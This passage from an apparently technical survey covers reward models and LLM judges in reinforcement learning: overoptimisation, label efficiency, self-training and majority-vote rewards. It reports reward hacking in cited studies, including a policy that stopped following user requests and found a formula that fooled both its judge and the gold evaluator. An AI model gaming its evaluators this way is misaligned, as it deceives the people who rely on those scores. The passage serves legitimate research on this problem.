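Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains to overoptimisation. On average, they fell 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges. When a 4B reasoning judge trained a 4B policy, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By the end, a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge of the same size had overtaken it. Under a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130, the 4B policy at step 320, and the two smaller policies near the end. Gao and colleagues had found earlier that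 policy size hardly changed the peak, but they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a larger policy may cover the same distance in fewer steps.

It is less clear whether the answer-only policies wrote better stories. The gold evaluator is an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues also used Qwen3-235B, a different judge from the same model family, to compare stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line, which a person reading several of them would probably notice. No human readers rated the stories.

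The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because the two versions were trained by different methods. It does show that the judges ranked differently on a fixed test than as rewards, even though the same gold evaluator set the standard for both.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

A test set counts every mistake equally. In training, a mistake matters only if the policy writes that kind of answer, and its effect depends on how the answer's reward compares with the others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked this out for a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed list of answers. If the answers have no features in common, the policy's internal score for answer *y*, from which its probability is calculated, changes at the rate

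$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where π(*y*) is the answer's current probability, *r*(*y*) its reward and *r̄* the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.5 in 30% of attempts, an excellent one worth 1 in 1%, and worthless ones otherwise. The average reward is 0.16. The score of the mediocre answer grows at 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 and that of the excellent one at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, about a twelfth as fast. Training can then settle on the mediocre answer for a long time.

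Suppose a faulty judge gives the mediocre answer zero. The average falls to 0.01, so training now makes the mediocre answer less likely while still making the excellent one more likely. This judge is less accurate but trains the policy faster. Other errors make almost no difference, such as a wrong score that still leaves an answer below the average. Shang and colleagues weighted mistakes in accuracy tests according to these differences. The weighted measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

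Errors on very rare answers also do little harm at first. But the mathematical guarantee weakens exponentially with the length of training, so in a longer run an answer must be far rarer for errors on it to be safely ignored. This is consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose policy trained for hundreds of iterations before it began exploiting its verifier.

Accuracy is a better guide when the judges differ only in size. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained reward models for programming in three sizes and compared them with two existing ones. Static accuracy here comes from RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models, and the last column is the trained policy's average score on coding benchmarks:

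| Reward model | Static accuracy | Trained policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| SkyworkRM-8B | 81.5% | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 72.2% | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 78.8% | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 82.9% | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 84.1% | 38.6 |

Among the three CodeScaler models, larger models were more accurate and trained better policies. This pattern does not hold across the whole table. SkyworkRM-8B is 9 points more accurate than AceCodeRM-7B, but the policy it trained scored 4 points lower. Even the smallest CodeScaler model worked better as a reward than either of them.

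*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) also compares judges of different sizes from one model family. Qwen2.5 judges with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters were each used to train the same kind of 7B policy, which answers questions about images. On one group of benchmarks, the policy scored 80.1 with the 7B judge, 85.9 with the 14B, 88.0 with the 32B and 90.1 with the 72B. More than half of the total gain came from the step from 7B to 14B.

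Researchers can also test a judge on the answers the policy writes during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for a 1.7B policy, checking all 25,600 of its answers in each run against an answer key. The new judge's reward is its estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of overoptimisation. However, training lasted only 100 steps, and the better reward only partly translated into a better policy, since it gave almost no usable signal in some groups of answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead designed a fixed test that tracks the quality of trained policies more closely than earlier tests do. It calls the mismatch between test accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap".

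### Judges trained on the policy's own answers

In mathematics, an answer key can replace the gold evaluator. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-1.7B policy on 3,000 problems with answers that a rule-based checker can't reliably assess, such as complicated expressions. The judges did not see reference answers. The researchers then tested the policy on five mathematics competitions.

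Training the study's best judge took three steps. The starting policy wrote 16 answers to each of a separate set of problems. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, labelled the answers as right or wrong. Qwen3-32B was then trained with GRPO to judge 18,774 of them, reasoning before each verdict and earning a reward when the verdict matched the label. For comparison, the study trained two more 32B judges on answers from other models, and used several judges with only a prompt.

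| Judge | Policy's average score |
|---|---:|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2 |
| Best of three reward models that output a number (7B–8B) | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the policy's answers | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.4 |
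| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4 |

A larger judge was again better, and replacing the prompted 1.7B judge with the prompted 32B one added 3 points. Training the judge was worthwhile only at the larger size. It raised the 32B judge's accuracy by 10 percentage points but hardly changed the 1.7B judge's, and the policy trained with the 1.7B judge was slightly worse than when that judge was only prompted.

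All three trained 32B judges became more accurate on held-out answers of the kind they were trained on, but only the one trained on the policy's own answers worked better as a reward than the prompted version. The other two had improved at judging answers from other sources. Similarly, Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that led a popular public benchmark, raised the policy's score by less than a point.

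The 32B judge trained on the policy's answers also beat GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model that had supplied its labels. This is weaker evidence against larger judges than the parameter counts suggest, because GPT-OSS-120B uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, whereas Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion. The trained judge's lead over the prompted 32B judge is also just 1.5 points. That lead comes largely from one competition, where the trained judge was 6.6 points ahead, and on another it was 3.5 points behind.

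In two further results, a larger judge helped little or not at all. On a set of physics problems, the policy scored 17.8 with the prompted 1.7B judge and 16.5 with the prompted 32B judge. In mathematics, when the judges could see reference answers, going from 1.7B to 32B added only 0.5 points. This small gain would be expected if size mainly helps a judge work out the right answer for itself.

A verifier with accuracy above 80% can still make a policy worse. In a separate experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues tested verifiers on 168 hard cases of deciding whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. A specialised 1.5B verifier agreed with human labels 83% of the time, and about 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 95% and 3%. They then used each verifier to train a 4B policy on problems that need such answers. The policy's average benchmark score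 rose from 13.3 to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B but fell to 9.5 with the specialised verifier. On easier problems, mostly with numerical answers, policies trained with the two verifiers scored within a point of each other.

### When the gold evaluator is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to that of Raychev and colleagues, but their result at first seems to be the opposite. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold evaluator and Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters as judges. The policies answered general requests, and each judge scored the answers from 0 to 9.

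The results with answer-only judges resembled the curves from 2022. Larger judges delayed overoptimisation and raised the peak, but the gold evaluator's scores for every policy had fallen badly by the end. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the 14B judge a list of criteria for each request prevented the decline, although the list improved the judge's agreement with the gold evaluator.

With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising throughout training, which static agreement had not predicted. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold evaluator, a 14B answer-only judge scored 87.8 and a 4B reasoning judge 85.9, yet the 4B judge trained the policy with the higher gold score. The researchers read that policy's answers and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It had settled on a formula that misled both its judge and the gold evaluator. The formula also worked on a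 public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where this 8B policy scored about 90% in creative writing, ahead of several much stronger models.

A rising gold score is therefore evidence of quality only while the gold evaluator remains reliable. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could manipulate a judge. The same doubt applies to the creative-writing ratings, where the gold evaluator highly rated a policy that opened nearly every story the same way.

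Liu and colleagues also found that the benefit of reasoning depended on how the judge was trained to reason. Their successful judges were trained first to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning and then with GRPO. Judges trained with GRPO alone scored nearly as well on the fixed test, at 85.1 and 86.0, but led to overoptimisation just as the answer-only judges did. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone, so their finding may reflect this training method more than reasoning itself.

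### Do the results conflict?

Within the Qwen3 family, a larger judge usually trained a better policy in both the creative writing and mathematics studies. Their overall results seem to conflict on what makes a good reward. In creative writing, a larger judge was the safest improvement, and further judge training could do harm. In mathematics, a trained 32B judge beat a model with almost four times as many parameters.

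The two studies also agree more than they seem to on training the judge. In the creative-writing study, Raychev and colleagues trained every judge on stories written by people and then used it on stories written by a model. Similarly, the judges in the mathematics study that were trained on other models' answers became more accurate on that kind of data without becoming better rewards. Raychev and colleagues didn't train a judge on the policy's own stories, so their study can't show whether doing so would have closed the gap between accuracy and reward quality.

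The disagreement about reasoning is harder to explain. In mathematics, even the prompted 1.7B judge, which reasoned before scoring, trained a better policy than reward models four times its size that only output a number. When reference answers were available, it also beat the specialised 1.5B verifier, which doesn't reason, by 3 points. The results probably differ between fields because working through a mathematical problem can expose an error, whereas an argument about which of two stories is better can support either choice. But the judges in mathematics also differed in family and training, and none of these studies compares the same answer-only and reasoning judges in both fields.

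If training on the policy's answers is what helps, doing it once may not be enough, because those answers change. Gao and colleagues estimated the value of repeating it. Suppose developers divide a run of total distance *d* into *k* equal stages and retrain the judge at the start of each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

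Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, up to some unmeasured limit. Every stage also needs fresh labels. In the mathematics study, a much stronger model could generate these labels for a 1.7B policy, but developers training the strongest model available have no stronger model to generate them.

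## How many human labels does a judge need?

Without a stronger model to label a judge's training data, developers ultimately depend on people. Published judges have used anywhere from about 2,000 expert labels to several hundred thousand, and one method uses none. These counts are hard to compare because a label may be a choice between two answers, a verdict on a proof, or the correct answer to a question, which a program can use to mark any number of attempts.

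### Diminishing returns from comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data as well as the size of the reward model, but they found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. Let *M* be the number of labelled comparisons and *K* the KL budget, the largest KL divergence that the policy may reach. The largest achievable gain in true reward then grows roughly as

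$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

How much a policy can improve depends on how many human comparisons the judge has learned from and how far training can move the policy from its starting point, and the smaller of the two sets the limit. Collecting more labels therefore doesn't help when the policy has to stay close to its starting point, and more training can't make up for a judge that has learned from few comparisons.

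The proof uses a simplified setting with a very large set of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share *p* of the answers is relevant. The judge learns from *M* pairs, each labelled with the better answer. Those pairs contain at most 2*M* different answers, about 2*pM* of which are relevant to a new prompt, and the labels give no information about the rest. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the highest of about 2*pM* random draws. For a standard normal distribution, the highest draw is on average 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. For *n* draws, this average never exceeds √(2 log *n*).

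The KL budget imposes its own limit. A policy that ignores the rewards gains nothing on average. By a standard inequality, a policy at divergence *K* from it gains at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2, for any positive *t*. This is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*). Together, the two limits give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Suppose *p* is 0.01 and *K* is large enough not to affect the bound. The bound is then 3.26σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.45σ with 1,000,000, so a hundred times as many labels raises it by 37%. Another hundredfold increase would raise it by 21%, to 5.39σ. Optimising beyond *K* = log(1 + 2*pM*) risks overoptimisation without raising the bound. With 10,000 comparisons, that value of *K* corresponds to choosing among about 550 answers in best-of-N sampling, and with 1,000,000, among about 54,000.

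Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can come close to this bound. If annotators compare every pair in a set of about √(2*M*) answers, the labels give a complete ranking, and the policy can take the highest-ranked relevant answer. Since log √*M* is half of log *M*, this policy comes within a factor of √2 of the bound when *M* and *K* are large. The growth rate is the same for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

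These assumptions leave out much of what makes a reward model useful. Because the rewards are independent, the judge can't learn about one answer from similar ones, and the single number *p* represents all generalisation between prompts. The rewards are also normally distributed, so a longer search keeps finding better answers. But when an answer can only be right or wrong, the search ends at the first right one. The formula therefore suits preferences better than correctness.

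The researchers then tested the formula on real reward models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. Qwen3-4B wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold evaluator labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. Each model then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest gold score it reached with any number of candidates.

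For the 0.6B model, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √*M* and 57% for a straight line in *M*. Across the three model sizes, the √(log *M*) formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, or 95% to 96% after the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

The data clearly rule out gains proportional to *M* or √*M*, but are less decisive about plain log *M*. For the 0.6B model, log *M* explained 99.0% of the variation and fit slightly better than √(log *M*) when the labels were noisy, while results from the larger models favoured √(log *M*). Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 30 million would add a further 59% of the gain made between 600 and 300,000 under √(log *M*), but 74% under log *M*. The labels came from a model rather than from people, and the judges selected or reweighted existing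 answers instead of training a policy. Since larger datasets added whole prompts with 300 comparisons each, the curve measures the value of covering more prompts, not of labelling the same prompts more thoroughly.

### Letting the judge label the rest

If extra human labels add so little, cheap pseudo-labels might replace many of them. Self-training, an old technique in machine learning, does this with the judge's own verdicts. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied it to preference judges in four steps:

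1. Fit the judge to the pairs that people have labelled.
2. Have the judge pick a winner in every unlabelled pair. Its choice becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Keep only the pairs in which the judge gives its choice a probability of at least 0.8.
4. Retrain the judge on the human-labelled pairs and the kept ones, then return to step 2.

The third step is essential because retraining on every pseudo-label, rather than only the confident ones, would mainly teach the judge to repeat its current choices. Confident choices are more likely to be right, and training on them extends the judge's standard to prompts that no person has labelled.

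The researchers took about 700,000 labelled pairs from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models:

| Judge | Human-labelled pairs | Before self-training | After three rounds | With all labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Here self-training improved the judge itself. The larger model gained 88% of what the hidden labels would have given it, although it started with a quarter as many human labels as the smaller model, Gemma-2B. Gemma-2B gained 76% of what the hidden labels would have given it and hardly improved after the second round. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter judge that earlier developers had already trained on preferences, rose from 58.0% to 70.1% with no new human labels.

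Even so, 43,750 labels is a lot for a field that depends on experts to provide them. The unlabelled pairs came from the same datasets as the labelled ones, so the judge only had to extend its standard to similar answers. He et al. also did not train a policy against the improved judges in these comparisons. RewardBench is a weak guide to wider ability. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve results on seven newer tests.

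### When the policy improves instead

Some studies train a judge on far fewer labels and use it to find training data for the policy. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, started with 200 mathematics problems with known answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, wrote a solution to each. The researchers marked the solutions against the answers and used them to train a second copy of the model to output "true" or "false" for a solution.

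The policy then attempted 100,000 problems without known answers, and the judge accepted 34,731 of the solutions. To find the ones it was surest about, the researchers calculated the entropy of its output,

$$h = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the probability it gives to each possible next token *v*. Entropy is near zero when almost all the probability is on one token and higher when it is spread out. They set the cut-off at the most confident tenth, which left 2,911 solutions, and fine-tuned the policy to imitate these along with the labelled examples:

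| Training data for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None (starting policy) | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
| 200 labelled, plus all 100,000 unlabelled without a judge | 25.6% |
| 200 labelled, plus the 34,731 solutions the judge accepted | 27.4% |
| 200 labelled, plus 285 confident ones from 10,000 unlabelled | 28.2% |
| 200 labelled, plus 2,911 confident ones from 100,000 unlabelled | 30.1% |
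| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6% |

Selection mattered more than volume, as 285 solutions that passed a strict filter did at least as well as 34,731 that the judge had merely accepted. A larger pool still helped, because it contained more solutions that passed the filter. On questions about images, the method raised Llama3-8B from 52.2% to 54.1% with 200 labels, while an earlier method reached 54.5% with 2,000.

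Kato and colleagues trained the judge once, on the 200 labelled problems, and never updated it, so only the policy improved. They used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training and where to set the confidence cut-off. If the run with 3,000 labels relied on the same 500, it used about five times as many labels in total, not fifteen. With 500 test problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

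*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Again the policy improved, and no judge was trained. The policy was rewarded for matching the known answer on labelled questions and its own most common answer on unlabelled ones. These majority answers may be wrong, so the difficulty is knowing which to trust.

Their solution was to follow each question through training. At every pass through the data, they recorded the share of attempts that matched the known or majority answer, and these shares form the question's trajectory. They then measured how closely the trajectory of each unlabelled question resembled the average one for trusted questions, using the cosine similarity

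$$\frac{\sum_j P_u^{(j)}\,\bar{P}^{(j)}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \big(P_u^{(j)}\big)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j \big(\bar{P}^{(j)}\big)^2}}$$

where *P*_u⁽ʲ⁾ is the share for the unlabelled question at pass *j* and *P̄*⁽ʲ⁾ is the trusted average. Suppose the average rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. A question that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.997, one that stays at 0.9 scores 0.926, and one that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2 scores 0.71. The method thus favours questions on which agreement grows as it does on questions the policy is really learning. Growing agreement on a wrong answer would look the same, so the method can only work on average. It did so in this study, where the tenth of questions with the best-matching trajectories had accuracy more than 40 points above that of the worst-matching tenth.

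A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 45.6% on mathematics benchmarks when trained on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, and 45.5% when trained on 45,000 labelled questions. The tenfold reduction in labels overstates the benefit of the unlabelled questions, because a policy trained on the 4,000 labelled questions alone already reached 43.1%, so the other 41,000 labels added only 2.4 points.

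The unlabelled questions helped more when labels were scarcer. With 1,000 labelled questions alone, the policy averaged 39.4%. Adding 3,000 unlabelled questions selected by trajectory matching raised this to 42.6%, but when Yang and colleagues added them without selection, the average rose to no more than 40.0%. The best policy trained on 45,000 questions without labels reached 38.3%. On Llama-3.1-8B, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while training on both labelled and selected unlabelled questions kept improving the policy.

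### Which items are worth labelling

Both of these studies began with a fixed set of labelled questions. Developers can save more by choosing what to label as training proceeds. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, asked how much a known answer would change what the policy learns from a question. They calculated the GRPO advantages of the policy's attempts twice, once with the true answer (*A*) and once with the majority answer (*Ã*), and measured the distance between the two lists:

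$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

This is called the corrective advantage gap. If the majority answer is right, the lists are identical and the gap is zero, so a human label would change nothing. If five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and two of the others are correct, the gap is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the others is correct, the gap is 2.8, because the true answer would stop the policy from learning the wrong one but leave no correct attempt to reinforce. A label helps most when the policy sometimes finds the right answer but more often repeats the same wrong one.

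Calculating a question's gap requires its human label, so developers can't use the gap itself to decide which labels to buy. A system called CARE instead trains two small classifiers on the model's internal activity, the spread of its answers and their lengths. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right. If it predicts that the answer is right, training uses that answer. The second estimates the gap for the remaining questions. CARE requests labels for those with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest.

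The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. In the rows for random choice and for the true gap, training used the majority answer for every question without a label:

| Labels used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by the true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
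| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random 20% of the questions did not help here, because the policy still trained on wrong majority answers among the other 80%. CARE even beat selection by the true gap, most likely because it discarded doubtful questions instead of training on them. When Wang and colleagues removed the unlabelled questions from the other methods, those methods improved too. A small set of labels can therefore seem useless when the problem is the bad pseudo-labels mixed in with it. As in the previous studies, the aim was to improve the policy, and the classifiers only sorted its training questions.

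Liu and colleagues used a general preference judge's mistakes to decide what to label next. They tested the judge on human-labelled pairs and, for each mistake, retrieved eight similar pairs from a large unlabelled pool. When the judge was right, they retrieved fewer pairs the more confident it was, for example four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In a second stage, the trained judges filtered tens of millions more without human help.

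Curation kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. People had fully verified fewer than 500,000. Adding curated pairs improved the judge, while adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely helped. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter judge averaged 75.2% on seven tests, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open judge, which had 70 billion parameters. Better data thus made up for a fortyfold difference in size, at least in static accuracy. However, a judge from this series barely helped when Aggarwal and colleagues used it as a reward for mathematics.

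Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, worked out how much selection could save in principle. The theory covers half-spaces, which are rules that divide items by a flat boundary. A reward model is such a rule if training changes only its last layer. It then prefers answer *a* to answer *b* when

$$w \cdot \big(\varphi(a) - \varphi(b)\big) > 0$$

where φ is the model's fixed numerical representation of an answer and *w* holds the weights that it learns.

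A learner that gets labels for random items needs roughly in proportion to 1/ε of them to reach an error rate of ε. If it can invent any item and ask for its label, the number it needs is proportional to log(1/ε), because each well-chosen question eliminates a large share of the remaining possibilities. Going from 1% error to 0.1% takes ten times as many labels with random items, but only 1.5 times as many with invented ones.

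In practice, annotators label answers that already exist. Sharma proved that choosing from an unlimited pool of existing items is nearly as good as creating new ones if two conditions hold. Items or their mirror images must occur in every direction of the feature space, and no flat boundary through the origin may contain a positive share of them. If either condition fails, some cases take about 1/ε labels, however large the pool. Even when both hold, for any pool size some distribution still takes about 1/ε labels, so a sufficient size can't be fixed in advance. A large pool saves labels only if it includes the rare items on which nearly identical judges disagree. The main results assume that annotators never make mistakes, which is unrealistic for human preferences.

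### Expert labels for proofs

Mathematical proofs are especially laborious to label because an annotator has to follow the whole argument. DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's proof-writing model, relied on expert labels at the start. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the work by having people check batches of machine-made labels instead of labelling each proof.

The researchers collected proofs from several sources and had four language models write or alter others. Three models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. They grouped these proofs by problem source, author model and writing method, so that labelling errors were likely to be similar within each group, or slice. People checked a sample of each slice in three rounds, covering about 0.5%, 1% and 2.5% of the proofs, and always at least 30. The unanimous verdicts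 had to match human judgment in 75% of cases in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. If a slice failed any round, the researchers discarded all of it.

Of 30 slices, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%, though agreement in a slice that only just passed could be as low as about 79%. The final training set had 20,904 proofs, including about 4,300 from human sources and 1,500 deliberately worthless ones. The audit took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand.

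Training on these labels raised the judge's accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs from 71.6% to 76.8% for an 8B model, from 71.9% to 79.0% for a 14B model and from 72.5% to 82.4% for a 32B model. The three sizes were almost equally accurate before training, so larger models did clearly better only after training on suitable data. Based on the researchers' breakdown by type of error, the trained 8B judge still accepted about 43% of wrong proofs, down from 56%.

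Broad coverage in the training data may matter more than having a person label every item. The researchers compared their 8B judge with OPC-R1-8B, which other developers had trained from the same base model on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs. On test proofs from OPC-R1-8B's own source, OPC-R1-8B was 82.0% accurate and the new judge 75.7%. On test proofs from the new judge's source, OPC-R1-8B scored 64.6%, below the untrained base model's 71.6%. Each judge did best on the kind of proof it had trained on, as Aggarwal and colleagues' judges had, but the new judge did better on average.

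Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, took the opposite approach and collected detailed labels on hard cases. To build a judge for university and doctoral-level proofs, they selected proofs on which an existing model gave conflicting verdicts across repeated runs. Experts with PhD-level training then examined every step, recorded the first fatal error, listed easily repaired mistakes, and suggested corrections. The researchers used about 2,000 of these annotations to train a 35-billion-parameter model. The reward depended on both the model's verdict and whether its explanation matched the expert's, so each label provided more information than "valid" or "invalid" alone.

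The next table shows the effect of each addition on 94 held-out proofs. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two preceding columns, so a judge can't score well by accepting or rejecting everything:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained with rewards for verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained with rewards for explanations too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
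| With more annotated hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With about 1,200 repaired proofs as well | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepting only if eight passes all agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

The additional expert labels initially lowered the overall score. Proofs on which a judge's verdicts disagree are often wrong, so the extra labels were mostly negative, and the judge learned to reject too many proofs. To restore the balance, Kong and colleagues had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added the repairs that two strong models approved. This required no further expert verdicts and improved the score by nearly 13 points. The mix of right and wrong answers therefore matters as well as the difficulty when choosing difficult items to label.

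The finished judge outscored GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, which reached 70.6 on the same proofs. If a policy faced hard problems and only 5% of its proofs were valid, 8% of the proofs the base model accepted would be valid, compared with 22% for the finished judge. Most of the proofs the finished judge accepted would therefore still be wrong. The test used only 94 proofs, and although the proofs were new, the problems may not have been. The researchers used the judge to score models on their benchmark but did not train a policy against it.

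### Judgments without human labels

A pretrained language model has already read a great deal about what makes a statement true or an answer helpful. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to draw out this knowledge without any human labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that make sense together. For a set *D* of items *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, it looks for a high value of

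$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The first term measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. If it gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is −10.5, and at 0.6 it is −51. On its own, this term would favour giving every item the same label, so the second term, *I*(*D*), counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct, or preferring A to B and also B to A. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

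The search starts with eight random labels. At each step the model labels or relabels one item and fixes any contradictions that result. The search keeps every change that raises the score and, at first, some that lower it, which helps it escape a bad start. The researchers then train a judge on the final labels.

With Llama 3 models, judges trained this way were as accurate as judges trained on the benchmarks' correct labels at checking school mathematics and recognising common misconceptions. On the misconceptions test, they were moderately less accurate at 8B but equally accurate at 70B. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, they beat judges trained on crowdworkers' labels. The method's largest advantage over people was in guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, where it was 80% accurate and human annotators were 60% accurate.

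Wen and colleagues also tested reward quality. They used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant, which they compared with one whose reward model was trained on production-quality human labels. A separate Anthropic reward model, used as the gold evaluator, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better in chat and safety but worse in mathematics and coding, where correctness matters most.

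The method can only find standards that the model already associates with the task. The researchers tested this by inventing a person who likes poems that mention the sun and asking the model which of two poems was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guessing, because nothing in the task indicated that mentioning the sun mattered. The method could fail in the same way on an organisation's own policies or a new standard of proof.

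*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests why a few labels and a search for coherence might work well together. A large model can fit a small set of labels in many ways, most of which fail on new cases. Preferring the most coherent fit narrows the choice to standards that are simple for the pretrained model. On this account, coherence reduces the number of labels a judge needs, and the labels it still needs determine which of several coherent standards it learns.

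## Can agreement among a model's own answers replace labels?

Internal coherence maximisation finds labels that fit together and then trains a separate judge on them. A simpler approach uses the policy as its own judge. The policy answers each question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, or those in which the policy was most confident. The standard of correctness therefore changes with every update to the policy. If such rewards stayed accurate, developers would need only questions, which are much cheaper to collect than answers.

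### Votes and confidence as rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, built a reward from majority votes. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the policy trains on the questions it will face in the test, without their answers. It writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common final answer, *â*, becomes the pseudo-label. The reward for answer *y* to question *x* is

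$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer of } y \text{ is } \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

GRPO then updates the policy on 32 of the 64 answers. This method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, training on votes did almost as well as training on the true answers to the same problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), another early study, suggests that this may work because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt, so the policy can learn from its votes for as long as that advantage lasts.

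Voting requires short final answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards avoid this requirement by using the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own words. Suppose an answer has *n* tokens, the policy gives token *v* a probability of *p*ₜ(*v*) at position *t*, and the vocabulary has |*V*| tokens. Four common rewards are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Probability:}\quad & \prod_{t} p_t(y_t) \\
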